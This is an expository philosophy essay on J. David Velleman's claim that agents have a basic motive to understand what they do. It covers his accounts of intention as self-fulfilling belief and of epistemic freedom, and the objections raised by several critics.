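# Whether agents have a basic motive to act on what they understand

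## The claim and the problem it answers

The American philosopher J. David Velleman holds that people have a standing motive to do what makes sense to them. They want to know what they are doing and why, and this inclines them towards actions they can explain to themselves and away from actions that would puzzle them. His more unusual claim is that this curiosity about themselves accounts for their ability to govern their own behaviour and act for reasons, and so for their being agents at all.

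The view belongs to the philosophy of action, which asks what separates the things a person does from the things that merely happen to him. The line is hard to draw. A person who coughs, blinks or blushes does something in a thin sense, although he is passive throughout. A spider crossing a table does more, because it controls its own legs and is heading somewhere. An adult who weighs his options, settles on one and carries it out seems to do more still. Velleman is concerned with this last kind of behaviour, full action, which the agent himself governs. In *Replies to Discussion on The Possibility of Practical Reason*, Velleman (2004) accepts a critic's complaint that he never gets beyond such cases. He writes that the capacity to chew gum may raise interesting questions, but that they are nothing compared with those that arise when someone deliberates between alternative futures and brings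 one of them about for a good reason.

### The standard account and the missing agent

Most philosophers of action start from a causal account. Ally's *Action, Reason and Will* gives the example of a bidder at an auction who wants an antique alarm clock, believes that she can bid for it by raising her arm, and so raises her arm. According to the standard account, the desire and the belief together cause an intention to raise the arm, the intention causes the arm to go up, and the movement counts as her action because it was caused in this way. If a neighbour had jerked her elbow, the same movement would have been something that happened to her. Citing the desire and the belief also gives her reason for bidding, so the same pair of mental states both causes the movement and shows why it seemed worth doing to her.

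The desire and belief have to cause the movement in the right way. If the thought of winning the clock by raising her arm excited her so much that the arm flew up in a spasm, her desire and belief would have caused the movement, but she would not have made a bid. Philosophers have found it difficult to say what "the right way" is, but few have given up the account for that reason. Donald Davidson gave it its modern form in the 1960s. Its central idea is that explaining an action by the agent's reasons is a kind of causal explanation, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, this remains the dominant position. The account is appealing because it needs only desires, beliefs, intentions and ordinary causation, so it can treat actions as natural events like any others.

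Velleman thinks the account leaves out the agent. In a sentence that Ally quotes, he writes that reasons cause an intention and the intention moves the body, "but nobody - that is, no person - does anything".

A defender of the standard account can answer that the bidder's raising her arm simply consists in those events, much as digesting a meal consists in events in the stomach and gut, and that a textbook on digestion can leave out the digester. Velleman accepts much of this answer. He agrees that some set of events must add up to the agent's doing something, and he does not believe in a special kind of causation by persons, over and above causation by events. But he objects that the events in the standard account do not add up to the agent's doing something, because they can all occur while the person takes no part. Suppose an addict wants heroin, believes that his dealer has some, and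 walks to the dealer's door because of that desire and that belief. He fits every clause of the account, yet he may be a helpless onlooker to the craving that moves him. If so, the standard account leaves out whatever distinguishes him from the bidder.

Velleman also disagrees with Davidson about reasons. Davidson treated being moved by a desire and a belief as the same process as responding to a reason that justifies the action. Velleman regards them as two processes, because someone can act from a motive without treating anything as a justification for the action.

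Some people who take the complaint seriously don't draw Velleman's conclusion from it. *Agency and Alienation* takes up his problem of finding an agent "amid the workings of the mind" and argues that the search is a mistake. It says philosophers should reject the standard account, as usually understood, and look instead at the agent's place in the world she inhabits. The disagreement matters for what follows because Velleman's remedy adds one more mental state to the causal story. Anyone who thinks the story lacks a person because it consists entirely of mental events will still think so after the addition. The remedy can work only if the problem was which events the standard account picked out.

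### The hypothesis

Near the beginning of *Practical Reflection* (1989), Velleman describes a man who is walking up a street and suddenly forgets why. He recognises the street and knows that he is walking. But he cannot say where he was going or what for, so in an ordinary sense he does not know what he is doing, and he stops.

Velleman thinks the man stops because he wants to understand what he is doing, and he would not understand it if he kept walking. Once he remembers his errand, he can set off again. The case illustrates the idea but proves little by itself. The man also has a practical reason to stop, since he may be walking the wrong way, and a wish to save himself trouble would stop him just as surely. A defender of the standard account could add that he has temporarily lost the belief that connected his walking with anything he wanted.

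Still, the example shows how a wish to understand could affect behaviour, when one would expect curiosity to lead to thinking and not to walking or standing still. A person can come to understand his conduct in two ways. He can act and work out the explanation afterwards, or he can wait until he has an explanation and then act. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, credits the psychologist Prescott Lecky with the insight that one desire for self-knowledge can drive both processes. When a person takes the second way, his wish to understand himself steers him towards intelligible actions, meaning that he can say what he is doing and explain why, in the light of what he believes about himself and his situation.

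On Velleman's account, the motive for self-understanding works alongside other motives. The bidder at the auction wants the clock, and this desire helps to raise her arm. Because she knows that she wants the clock, a bid would make sense to her before she makes it, so the motive for self-understanding reinforces her desire. If she felt an impulse to bid for a stuffed pike in the next lot, and could not connect the impulse with anything she wanted or believed, the motive would hold her back. Velleman writes that the agent ordinarily understands his behaviour as the product of both his motive and this very understanding of his behaviour in light of that motive.

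Velleman argues that such a motive would explain three features of agents. The agent himself, and not just his desires, produces his action, because the motive plays the causal role we attribute to him. He acts for reasons, because a reason for doing something is a consideration in light of which doing it would make sense. His future is open to his decision, because his intention is an expectation that tends to bring about what he expects.

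He does not claim to have proved any of this. His arguments are inferences to the best explanation. If agents have this motive, several features of agency that otherwise look mysterious become less so. In the 2004 replies, he says the arguments are meant to establish only that the idea is worth exploring for its explanatory power. Someone who finds nothing mysterious in those features will see little reason to explore it.

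### Three claims

Velleman makes three different claims about the motive, and an argument for one of them can easily pass for an argument for another.

- The possibility claim: a creature with this motive, suitably placed in its psychology, would be an agent.
- The necessity claim: nothing that lacks this motive is an agent.
- The psychological claim: human beings have this motive, and it helps to govern their ordinary actions.

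The motive must be "suitably placed" because a man could have it, and fill diaries with observations about himself, without his interest in himself ever affecting what he did next.

The possibility claim can be true even if the necessity and psychological claims are false. Suppose there are two species. Members of the first have the motive for self-understanding and use it to govern their behaviour. Members of the second, the planners, govern theirs by making plans and holding themselves to them, and do not care whether they understand what they do. Suppose also that human beings are planners. The possibility claim is then true, because members of the first species are agents. The necessity claim is false because planners are agents without the motive, and the psychological claim is false because human beings lack it. A defender of the necessity claim will reply that planners do not really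 govern themselves. That may be right, but it needs a separate argument, because it does not follow from the possibility claim.

Velleman makes this separation himself, at least in part. He says his arguments may be of philosophical interest even if people lack the motive, because they show that something could satisfy our concept of agency whether or not human beings do. He adds that, in his experience, philosophers have no interest in purely possible agents, and most find the psychological claim implausible. He concedes that his philosophical reasons for wanting the psychological claim to be true are not reasons for believing it, so he turns to experiments for evidence.

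Velleman states the necessity claim most plainly in the 2004 replies. He argues that someone who stops fitting his own behaviour into his understanding of the world has stopped deciding what to do and no longer functions as an autonomous agent.

If the necessity claim is true and the psychological claim is false, then no human being is an agent. Velleman accepts this risk because he thinks words such as "action", "reason" and "choice" have descriptive content, and it could turn out that nothing in our world fits the description. He attributes to the philosopher Alfred Mele the view that these words are names for whatever is there in the part of human life to which we apply them. If the words are names, ordinary human conduct sets the standard, and discovering that people lack the motive would refute the necessity claim. If they are descriptions, the same discovery could mean either that the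 necessity claim is false or that people are not the agents they take themselves to be.

Most of Velleman's constructive work depends only on the possibility claim. His accounts of intention, the agent's part in causing an action, reasons and the open future all describe what a creature would be like if it had the motive, and one can assess them on those terms. Whether a nonhuman creature could be an agent also depends only on the possibility claim. But the accounts explain what people actually do only if the psychological claim is true as well, because a motive can't explain the behaviour of people who don't have it.

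Velleman uses the necessity claim to explain what binds every agent. He is a constitutivist, which means he holds that standards for action follow from what it is to act or to be an agent. A standard that rests on a motive seems to bind only those who have the motive. According to *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, Velleman's solution is that the demands of practical reason can be objective by being part of the practical point of view, the standpoint of anyone who is deciding what to do, even if they are not part of the fabric of the world. That works only if nobody can take up this standpoint without the motive. If planners who lack the motive are possible, they can ask what to do and be indifferent to the answer that a certain action would be intelligible.

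Apparent counterexamples, in which someone acts although the motive seems absent or inactive, count against the necessity claim. If they are common, they also count against the psychological claim. They do not count against the possibility claim. Experiments on people bear only on the psychological claim, unless we assume that human beings are agents. In that case, good evidence that people lack the motive would also count against the necessity claim.

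### The works

Velleman developed the view over two decades and changed parts of it as he went, so it helps to know which work says what.

- 1989: *Practical Reflection*, the most extended statement of the theory. CSLI Publications' *Practical Reflection*, the publisher's page for the reissue, describes its guiding image, a face in the mirror that is trying to see itself and at the same time presenting itself to be seen. People try to understand their conduct, and they help the effort along by making their conduct intelligible.
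- 1992: "What Happens When Someone Acts?", the article that sets out the complaint against the standard account. Here Velleman gives the agent's role to a desire to act in accordance with reasons, which on his view of reasons comes to a desire to do what makes sense.
- 1996: Velleman (1996), in *The Possibility of Practical Reason*, asks whether a person's reasons depend on what he already wants, and argues that the usual choice between yes and no is a false one. In 2000 the article gave its title to a collection of his papers. In the introduction to that book he disavowed the end of the article as "tortured" and "unworkable".
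- 2006: *Self to Self*, a second collection, with a new edition in 2020. It contains "From Self Psychology to Moral Philosophy", an essay of 2000 in which he reviews the psychological evidence.
- 2009: *How We Get Along*, which brings in a comparison between agents and actors. In a reply to critics Velleman explains that the actor he has in mind has no script and no fictional part. He improvises as himself, reacts to his actual circumstances, and lets what it makes sense to do guide how he goes on.

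## What the motive is a motive for

The man who forgot his errand knew that he was walking but not why. Velleman's motive is a desire for both self-awareness, which is knowing what one is doing, and self-understanding, which is being able to explain it. The first part of *Practical Reflection* has a chapter on each, according to CSLI Publications' table of contents.

In practice, knowing what you are doing often means knowing why, because some descriptions of an action include its explanation. A man walking up the street may also be going to the chemist's to collect a prescription. If he has only the first description in mind, he can still wonder what he is up to, but not if he has the second. Velleman thinks people look for these fuller descriptions, which cover the motives and traits behind an action.

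He also pairs explaining with predicting, saying that people want to find themselves "explicable and predictable". But someone who has touched every lamp-post on his way to work for ten years can predict that he will touch the next one, and may still have no idea why he does it. In *Velleman on the Work of Human Agency*, Schapiro (2014) makes a related point about weakness of will. A person may foresee that she will give in to temptation and still be opaque to herself when she does. The forgetful man, at least, needs an explanation. He could have predicted that he would reach the top of the street if he kept going, but this would not have helped him.

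A person can satisfy the motive before or after acting. Suppose a woman snaps at a colleague in a meeting and doesn't know why. She can't take the remark back, so she goes over the morning, remembers that he interrupted her twice, and concludes that she was angry. Velleman observes that we often grasp what someone is doing without effort, as we hear the meaning in a spoken sentence. When we don't, we have to want to work it out. A week later the woman feels an urge to leave the room before a vote. She can't connect the urge with anything, so she stays in her chair. This time the same desire to understand what she does has affected her action. Velleman calls these the intellectual and practical phases of a single activity, self-interpretation.

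Each phase affects the other. Now that the woman thinks she resents her colleague, walking out on him would puzzle her less, so the motive would do less to keep her in her seat. She may also be wrong about the resentment, since she had skipped breakfast. Velleman says that people who cannot identify what moved them sometimes invent a motive and project it back in time. A false explanation satisfies the desire for understanding as well as a true one, if the person believes it.

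### Four wordings

Velleman has described the motive differently in different works. In 1989 he called it a desire for self-knowledge, which inclines a person to do only what he already expects himself to do. In 1992 he called it a desire to "act in accordance with reasons". Ward (2019), in *Moving Stories*, notes that on the second version an agent need not have the concept of a reason, so long as the desire leads him to act reasonably. Wanting to know about oneself and wanting to do what one has reason to do seem to be different desires. They are connected only by Velleman's view that reasons are whatever would make an action intelligible.

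In the 1996 article, Velleman distinguishes two ways of stating the goal of an activity. The formal object is the goal stated only in terms of the activity itself, such as winning in a game or the quarry in a hunt. The substantive object is what winning or the quarry consists in. A chess player who knew he was supposed to win but had never heard of checkmate would have nothing to aim at. Velleman uses the distinction against philosophers who explain our response to reasons by a bare inclination to do whatever is rational. He argues that they haven't given the agent anything to aim at until they say what makes an action rational.

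The argument also applies to Velleman's own wording of 1992. A desire to act in accordance with reasons has only a formal object until he says what reasons are. "What would make sense" supplies a substantive object, because a person can check whether his motives and circumstances would explain a given action. In the collection named after the 1996 article, Velleman looks for what he calls the constitutive aim of action, something that makes for success in action as such.

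Velleman's *How We Get Along* (2009) starts from a more general motive. On Schapiro's account of the book, human beings have a "voracious appetite" for understanding things in general, including themselves, since each person is among the things he encounters. He becomes his own audience and wants what he does to be in character. Hazlett (2009), in a review also titled *How We Get Along*, finds the presentation new but most of the positions familiar from Velleman's earlier books.

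The 2009 book also gives other people a larger part. Schapiro takes from it the idea that one person's agency both depends on and contributes to another's. Suppose a customer starts haggling in a shop with fixed prices. The assistant is baffled and says nothing, and the customer, who thought he was negotiating, no longer knows what he is doing. People can negotiate, flirt or hold a meeting only if the others involved have roughly the same idea of what is going on. So the wish to make sense to others can grow out of the wish to make sense to oneself, at least where people act together, and Velleman need not add a second basic motive.

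The 1989 and 2009 wordings therefore describe the same motive, one more narrowly than the other. The 1992 wording describes that motive only if Velleman is right about reasons. Suppose a shy man hears someone take credit for his friend's work. He has a good reason to object, but he thinks of himself as a person who never speaks up, and objecting would surprise him. A desire to act on reasons seems to push him to speak, while a desire to make sense keeps him quiet. Velleman can answer that the man's loyalty would explain an objection, so speaking up would make sense after all. But someone who thinks the man would still have a reason to object even if he could find no such explanation will say that Velleman has described two motives under one name.

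### Causes and stories

"Making sense" is ambiguous in another way, because it can mean finding the causes of events or telling stories about them. The novelist E. M. Forster treated the two as much the same. He thought "The king died and then the queen died of grief" has a plot because it gives the cause of the queen's death.

Velleman (2003), in *Narrative Explanation*, argues that a story can convey understanding without any such link. Aristotle mentions a man who murdered Mitys and later died when a statue of Mitys fell on him. The murder didn't cause the statue to fall, yet the two deaths make a good story. Aristarchus proposed that the earth goes round the sun, and Copernicus proposed it again many centuries later. If Aristarchus didn't influence Copernicus, these events are also causally unconnected, but they hardly make a story as they stand. Velleman thinks the difference is in what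 the audience feels, because the murder arouses indignation and the falling statue gratifies it.

He calls this pattern an emotional cadence. Fear and anger can arise suddenly, and they prompt people to act in ways that end the emotion. Grief and gratification develop out of earlier feelings and don't prompt anything further. A story takes its audience from emotions that start something to emotions that settle it, much as we hear a clock's "tick" as a beginning and its "tock" as an end. By the end, the audience knows how to feel about the whole sequence but may still have no idea why the statue fell. Velleman warns that people can mistake the first kind of understanding for the second.

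The two kinds can recommend different actions. Suppose a doctoral student has spent six years on a dissertation, has lost interest in it, and now has a better offer elsewhere. Her desires and beliefs would explain leaving, but if she wants an action that completes a story, leaving is unsatisfying, because the six years would lead to nothing and she would never know what they had been about. Ward reports that Velleman explains the sunk-cost fallacy, the tendency to continue something because of what one has already put into it, in this way.

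Velleman has changed his mind about which kind of understanding agents seek. According to Ward, he first spoke of narrative because he thought it was a friendlier name for causal understanding. Critics had complained that his agents were too intellectual, and people would rather be the novelists of their own lives than study themselves as a scientist would. By 2007 he thought that practical reasoning pursues two separate kinds of understanding, and that a person who managed his life like a stock portfolio would lack a virtue of practical reason. In 2009 he made the narrative kind an optional supplement, "at least to some extent".

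Ward thinks this gets the order wrong. In his view, people first learn to follow the emotional patterns of stories, then develop from this the ability to explain themselves by their beliefs and desires. He objects that a general desire to act reasonably is not a component anyone knows how to build, and that Velleman's causal version therefore cannot explain how agents arise in nature.

"The Self as Narrator", an essay in *Self to Self*, gives an argument on the other side. A story about someone is usually coherent because it shows him acting for reasons. But Velleman explains reasons by what makes sense, so explaining what makes sense by reasons would be circular. He therefore needs an independent basis for what makes sense, and he finds it in causal explanation. On his account, people look for the action that their motives would best explain. The argument doesn't quite rule out Ward's alternative,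 since one can describe an emotional cadence without mentioning reasons.

Small actions are stronger evidence that the motive is for causal explanation rather than for a story. Someone posting a letter knows what he is doing and why, and it is hard to find an emotional arc in it. The philosopher Galen Strawson, whom Ward discusses, reports that he has no sense of his life as a narrative, but presumably he knows why he is posting a letter. Ward replies that people can follow emotional cadences without noticing, which is plausible for marriages and dissertations but less so for letters. It therefore seems best to treat the motive as one for everyday causal explanation, in terms of what a person wants and believes, and to treat a good story as something people often want as well.

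One worry about this reading is that everyday explanations are too easy to find. Schapiro describes sitting down to grade a stack of papers and realizing an hour later that she has only browsed the web, answered e-mails and shopped. She might well exclaim that she doesn't know what she has been doing. Yet her behavior has an ordinary explanation, since grading is duller than browsing the web. If any action with a motive counts as intelligible, the desire for intelligibility rules out very few actions.

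Velleman's best answer is that intelligibility comes in degrees. Browsing makes some sense, but grading makes more if the teacher thinks of herself as someone who does what she sat down to do. The problem is that a teacher who knows she is a hopeless procrastinator may find browsing easier to understand than grading.

### Four motives that resemble it

Velleman holds that inconsistency disturbs people because it gets in the way of comprehension, and that they want consistency because it is the form that intelligible things take. A person who wanted consistency for its own sake would be content to go on touching lamp-posts without knowing why, but a person who wanted to understand himself would not. Conversely, if someone who is always punctual arrives late because he stopped to help at an accident, he can easily explain it even though it breaks with his record.

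If Velleman's 2009 book is right, interest in oneself is a special case of curiosity about the world. But curious people often seek out puzzles, and some buy crosswords and detective novels. If their interest in themselves worked the same way, they would do baffling things for the pleasure of explaining them afterwards. The motive for self-understanding must therefore include a dislike of being puzzled by oneself that is strong enough to hold back an action. Velleman does write of the discomfort of not understanding oneself, but a desire to understand doesn't by itself imply this discomfort, so he has to assume it separately.

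Self-enhancement, the motive to think well of oneself, leads to different reactions than the motive for self-understanding when a person has a low opinion of himself. If a man who thinks he is dull gets a laugh at dinner, self-enhancement should make him enjoy it and try again, while the wish to understand himself should make him uneasy. The motives are harder to separate when someone who considers himself sensible has done something foolish, because either one would make him look for an excuse. Velleman still distinguishes not wanting to look irrational from not wanting to believe both that one is rational and that one has acted irrationally. If the man came to regard himself as a fool, the second desire would no longer make him look for an excuse, because he would no longer believe he was rational.

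*The wish to be good.* Velleman borrows a case from the psychologist Joseph Nuttin, in which a son is tempted to lie to his parents so he can go on holiday with his friends. If the son can find a story that fits the lie into his picture of himself, the motive for self-understanding doesn't oppose it, and Velleman accepts that his practical reason then condones the lie. If he can't, the motive restrains him. People tend to act in line with how they see themselves, so Velleman acknowledges that a moral philosophy built on this motive must explain why it is more rational to think of oneself as honest than as dishonest.

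### What "basic" means

Calling the motive basic means that people don't want self-understanding only as a means to something else. Self-understanding is often useful, because people who know what they are doing tend to get things done. But suppose a man finds himself standing in his garden with a shoe in his hand, with nothing to do that afternoon and nobody watching. If the motive is basic, he will still want to know how he came to be there. The motive can be basic even if it is part of the general appetite for understanding described in *How We Get Along*, just as someone who loves music may love a particular quartet without listening to it as a means of loving music.

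A basic motive need not be conscious. Ward compares it to his poker playing. He couldn't state the statistical rules for optimal betting, but his play may still be an attempt to follow them, and he plays better the closer he comes to them. Similarly, the bidder at the auction thinks about the clock, not about being intelligible. So if a person looks inward and finds no such motive, neither that person nor Velleman can refute the other without the experiments discussed later.

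The motive works mainly by supporting or restraining other motives, and it would have little effect in a creature that wanted nothing else. Calling it "basic" does not mean that it is the strongest. Velleman uses anger as an example. Something provokes a man, and his anger already disposes him to hit back. He recognises that he is angry and thinks of a retort that an angry man would make. His wish to make sense favours doing what he has thought of, so the thought and the anger produce the retort together. If he had put his racing heart down to too much coffee, he would have been less strongly motivated to make the retort.

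The motive can also redirect another motive without overriding it. Velleman quotes the psychologist Carl Rogers, who argued in 1951 that people mostly meet their needs in ways that fit their idea of themselves. Someone who believes he is never aggressive will not attack a rival openly, but he might express his aggression by giving the rival very frank advice.

### Lecky and the bad speller

Velleman takes the idea that one desire drives both phases of self-interpretation from the psychologist Prescott Lecky, who made a much larger claim for it. According to Velleman, Lecky's posthumous book *Self-Consistency* (1945) traces all motivation to the need to keep one's view of the world unified. Lecky put a person's view of himself at the centre of that view, and treated his other motives as expressions of the need for unity, with different immediate goals.

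Velleman needs the motive to be only one basic motive among others, and his theory would have trouble with Lecky's version. On Velleman's account, the wish to be intelligible supports the bid because the bidder already wants the clock. If she wanted the clock because she wished to be intelligible, something else would have to explain why wanting it made sense. Hunger is a more obvious problem for Lecky's version, since people want food whether or not eating would unify their view of the world. Lecky also wrote that nobody can feel secure in an incomprehensible world. If people want understanding for the sake of security, the motive isn't basic even for Lecky.

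Lecky's best-known example is an intelligent pupil who spells badly even after long tutoring, though he does well in subjects usually considered harder. Lecky concludes that the pupil doesn't lack ability. Someone once suggested to him that he was a poor speller, and he accepted this as part of his definition of himself. Now he resists learning, because a poor speller has to misspell a certain proportion of his words. Lecky adds that the pupil misspells words for the same reason that he refuses to be a thief, which is to be true to his idea of himself.

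Velleman calls this passage from Lecky one of the most remarkable in twentieth-century moral psychology. Lecky gives the same explanation for self-defeat and moral restraint, which seem to need different ones. Velleman sees the same kind of self-defeat in people who internalize racial and sexual stereotypes about themselves and so help to perpetuate them.

The passage is a weak account of bad spelling, though. Lecky infers from the pupil's success in other subjects that he has the ability to spell, but a reader today will think of dyslexia, which can make spelling hard for a bright child. The comparison with theft is also looser than Lecky suggests, because the pupil doesn't usually consider the correct spelling and decide against it, as someone walking past an open till might with taking the money. If the pupil's idea of himself affects his spelling, it probably does so less directly, by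 making him guess where another child would look the word up.

Velleman agrees that Lecky overstated his case. Bad spelling and refraining from theft have many causes, and he thinks the motive is unlikely to be the main one. He would like to believe that it is among them, so that Lecky's passage is "merely exaggerated rather than false". That is enough for his theory of action, provided the motive also has some influence on the many ordinary things people do.

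## Intention as a belief that makes itself true

Velleman's theory requires the motive for self-understanding to influence ordinary actions, so the motive has to act at some point between wanting to do something and doing it. Velleman places it where we would ordinarily say a person forms an intention and carries it out. He thinks an intention is a kind of belief. Someone who intends to post a letter expects to post it, and because he wants to know what he is doing, the expectation helps cause him to post it.

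### From anger to retaliation

In Velleman's example of the angry man, an insult arouses the man, who interprets his arousal as anger and thinks of retaliating. The anger and the thought together produce his retort. Suppose a colleague insults him by mocking his report in a meeting, and he thinks of retaliating by mentioning the colleague's failed project.

The motive for self-understanding affects what he thinks of doing. Because he believes he is angry, retaliating makes sense to him, while offering to fetch the coffee does not. The same motive then helps turn the thought into action. Now that he thinks he is about to retaliate, he will know what he is doing if he does, but if he found himself praising the colleague instead, he would be as lost as the man who forgot his errand.

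Velleman then retells the story in everyday words, calling the anger the man's motive and the thought of retaliating his intention. The man forms an intention that fits his motive, and then acts from the motive in the way he intended. Velleman finds the suggestion that such a thought is an intention in the work of the psychologists Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner. Their theory, based partly on experiments, is that people do what they think they are doing.

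The account also covers outbursts. If the man had thrown his cup before he noticed that he was angry, he would have acted from anger without any thought of what he was about to do. Velleman cites Carl Rogers's observation that people disown such behaviour, saying afterwards that they didn't know what they were doing and weren't really responsible.

But thinking of a retort is not yet intending to make it. The man could think of the failed project, enjoy the thought and keep quiet. He intends to retaliate only when he expects that he will, so Velleman has to explain what kind of expectation this is.

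### What kind of belief

In the lecture notes *Velleman on Intention*, Holton (2009) quotes Velleman's definition of an intention as an expectation that fulfils itself, is motivated by a desire for its fulfilment, and represents itself as an expectation of this kind. For example, a man who intends to retaliate believes that this very belief will cause him to retaliate.

Holton explains the part about desire with the case of an insomniac who believes he won't fall asleep. The belief is self-fulfilling because it keeps him awake, and he knows this. But he doesn't intend to stay awake, because he would much rather sleep. If he were guarding a camp and believed he would stay awake because he wanted to, we would be more willing to call his belief an intention.

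The definition still seems to include too much. Suppose the insomniac learns that people who confidently expect to fall asleep usually do. He wants to sleep, so he comes to expect it, and the expectation relaxes him and he falls asleep. His belief fits the definition, but he didn't fall asleep on purpose. Velleman can exclude this case by reserving the word "intention" for beliefs that make themselves true through the believer's wish to know what he is doing, as the angry man's belief does. The insomniac's belief makes itself true by relaxing him.

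Velleman treats intention as a kind of belief, but people can believe anything about the future, including that they will sleep or that it will rain, so he has to add a condition that picks out actions. A rival theory, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, doesn't need this condition. It holds that someone who intends to do something is already embarked on doing it, which explains why people intend only *to do* things.

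Langton (2004), in *Intention as Faith*, raises a different worry about the requirement that an intention represent itself as self-fulfilling. She considers someone who intends to buy butter. If Velleman is right, the shopper's belief that she will buy butter makes her buy it because she has a background aim of knowing what she is doing. But if someone asked whether she put the butter in her basket in order to know what she was doing, she would say no. Velleman compares this aim to our aim of avoiding pain as we move about a room, which guides us without our thinking of it. Langton thinks the comparison is too favourable to Velleman, because a person who learns that she was avoiding pain may say that she hadn't realised, while the shopper flatly denies having the aim. Langton concludes that, on Velleman's theory, everyone who intends anything is mistaken about why they act.

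The shopper's denial may be less of a mistake than Langton thinks. The shopper is right that she came for butter and not for self-knowledge, and Velleman agrees with her. She would be wrong only if she also denied that she would have hesitated if she had found herself holding the butter with no idea why. She also doesn't need to know about the background aim to see that her intention will fulfil itself. She only needs to expect to buy butter because she has decided to, which most shoppers would accept.

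### An open future

Velleman uses the idea of a self-fulfilling belief to explain why the future seems open to us when we decide. He presents the argument in "Epistemic Freedom", an article of 1989. Fernandes (2016), in *Varieties of Epistemic Freedom*, illustrates it with Tamsin, who is wondering whether to go to bed or stay up reading and is somewhat inclined to do each. Since she wants to know what she is doing, she has an additional motive for whatever she expects herself to do, and this is enough to tip the balance. Two statements are therefore true of her:

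- If she believes that she will go to bed, she will go to bed.
- If she believes that she will stay up reading, she will stay up reading.

Tamsin can't do both, so at most one of these beliefs will be true, but each would be true if she formed it. Velleman says that she has epistemic freedom, the freedom to affirm "any one of several incompatible propositions without risk of being wrong". A weather forecaster doesn't have this freedom, because his forecast doesn't affect the rain.

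This freedom differs from the kind people worry is ruled out by determinism, the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. Holton, in *Free Will XV*, quotes Velleman's distinction between the two. The future is causally open if the present state of the world and the laws of nature don't determine what will happen. It is epistemically open if they don't determine how we must describe the future to describe it correctly.

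Velleman's open future is compatible with determinism. Suppose determinism is true, and the state of the world this morning guarantees that Tamsin will expect to go to bed and will go. The future is then causally closed, but it is still true that if she had expected to stay up reading, she would have stayed up. Similarly, a match that stays in its box all day would have lit if someone had struck it, even if the past guaranteed that nobody would.

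It is also compatible with conclusive evidence about what someone will do. Velleman adapts an example from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in which a doctor says where a nurse will take a patient, and the nurse takes the patient there because the doctor said so. The doctor may have overwhelming evidence that the patient will end up in the operating theatre, including evidence that he is about to say "the operating theatre". But part of this evidence is that the nurse follows his instructions, which shows that he would also have been right to say "the X-ray room".

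A review of *Practical Reflection* in *The Philosophical Review* (1992) challenges how Velleman judges what would have happened. If the past guaranteed Tamsin's expectation, then a different expectation would seem to require a different past. Velleman rejects this backward reasoning. He holds the earlier causes fixed and asks only what a different expectation would have led to, as we do with the match. He makes an exception for foreknowledge. Tamsin's partner might know this morning that she will go to bed, but if she had decided to read, the partner's belief would have been false.

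Velleman explains why the future seems causally open to Tamsin, but he doesn't claim that it is. He thinks people confuse being entitled to say that any of several things will happen with its being possible for any of them to happen. Fernandes points out that philosophers who think freedom is compatible with determinism could instead use an account of this type to explain what freedom consists in.

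Epistemic freedom also has limits. Tamsin lacks it if she knows that someone has glued her to the armchair, because she then knows that expecting to go to bed wouldn't get her there. She also lacks it if she is so tired that she would go to bed whatever she expected, because a belief that she will read would then be false. Velleman accepts the consequence that we can't decide to do what we are overwhelmingly motivated to do. This is awkward, because a parent who runs into the road after a child seems to be a clear example of someone who has decided to act.

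#### Freedom or ignorance?

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Tomis Kapitan offer a simpler explanation: people can see several options as open only if they don't yet know which one they will take. The two explanations disagree about what happens if Tamsin's partner, who is always right, tells her that she will go to bed. According to Velleman, she can believe this and still sensibly deliberate, because whatever she decided she would do, she would be right. According to Levi and Kapitan, once she is sure, she has nothing left to decide. Everyday experience seems to favour Velleman. A man whose wife correctly predicts that he will order the fish can still read the menu and feel free to order the lamb, though perhaps he feels free because he doesn't quite believe her.

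Fernandes favours ignorance as the explanation, and gives a case in which Velleman's explanation seems to fail. Raamy is so stubborn that if he believed he would swim into a certain river, he would do so. But the river is full of crocodiles, and he is so afraid of them that he can't even imagine going in. The belief would be true if he formed it, yet he doesn't feel free to swim.

So a person must not only know that several predictions would be correct, but also seem able to make them. Velleman sometimes says that people form these beliefs at will, or because they want to. Fernandes replies that an ability to believe at will is as puzzling as the freedom Velleman set out to explain. If people form the beliefs because they want to, that would explain why Tamsin can expect to read if she most wants to read, but not why she also feels free to expect the opposite, as Velleman says she does.

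Velleman could answer that Tamsin is able, in an ordinary sense, to form either belief, since she would form the other one if her wishes were a little different. That may be enough for Tamsin, whose wishes are nearly balanced, and it helps explain why Raamy is different. But this answer relies on her ability to form either belief, so the fact that she can't be wrong explains only part of her sense of freedom.

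### Intending what one doubts

People seem to intend things they don't expect to achieve. In Donald Davidson's example, a man who wants to make ten legible carbon copies presses hard on his pen, but he doubts that the pressure will reach the tenth sheet. If it does, he will have made ten copies intentionally, so he seems to have intended to make ten without believing that he would.

Velleman replies that "intention" can mean either the goal with which someone acts or what he has decided to do. The man's goal is to make ten copies, but he has decided only to press hard in the hope of making them, and he has no doubt that he is pressing hard. This difference affects what he does next. If he regarded the ten copies as settled, he could promise them to ten people and put away the paper, but since he doubts that he will succeed, he will probably check the last sheet before doing either.

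Michael Bratman, who treats intentions as parts of the plans by which people organise their lives, has a case that is harder to handle in this way. A man intends to stop at a bookshop while cycling home. He knows that he tends to daydream on his bicycle and may well ride straight past, so he doesn't believe he will stop. Yet he has decided to stop, and stopping isn't just a goal he hopes to reach by doing something else. He may tie a ribbon to the handlebars as a reminder, which he would hardly bother to do if he were sure of stopping.

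Holton suggests that such cases involve partial belief, and that there may also be partial intentions. On this view, the cyclist partly intends to stop because he is fairly confident that he will. Velleman could accept this, since an expectation short of certainty might still influence what someone does. But partial intention doesn't fit every case, because the cyclist may think he will probably forget to stop and still firmly want to stop and have firmly decided to. Ally, who finds Velleman's view of intention implausible, proposes instead that an intention involves a commitment of the will. This fits the cyclist better, because a person can be wholly committed to doing something that he may forget to do.

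Velleman's distinction deals with Davidson's copier but not, I think it fair to conclude, with the cyclist.

### Believing ahead of the evidence

Before Tamsin decides to go to bed, she has no better evidence that she will go to bed than that she will read. If her decision is a belief, she forms it without sufficient evidence. Paul Grice raised this difficulty in 1971 for theories that connect intending with believing. As Fernandes explains the objection, a person needs grounds for a belief when she forms it, and having grounds afterwards doesn't help.

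Langton compares intention with what the psychologist and philosopher William James called faith. James imagines a climber in the Alps who can escape only by leaping across a chasm. He has never made such a leap. Confidence will steady his feet and he will get across, but if he doubts himself he will fall. The climber has no evidence that he can do it, but he believes it because he wants to, and the belief helps to make itself true.

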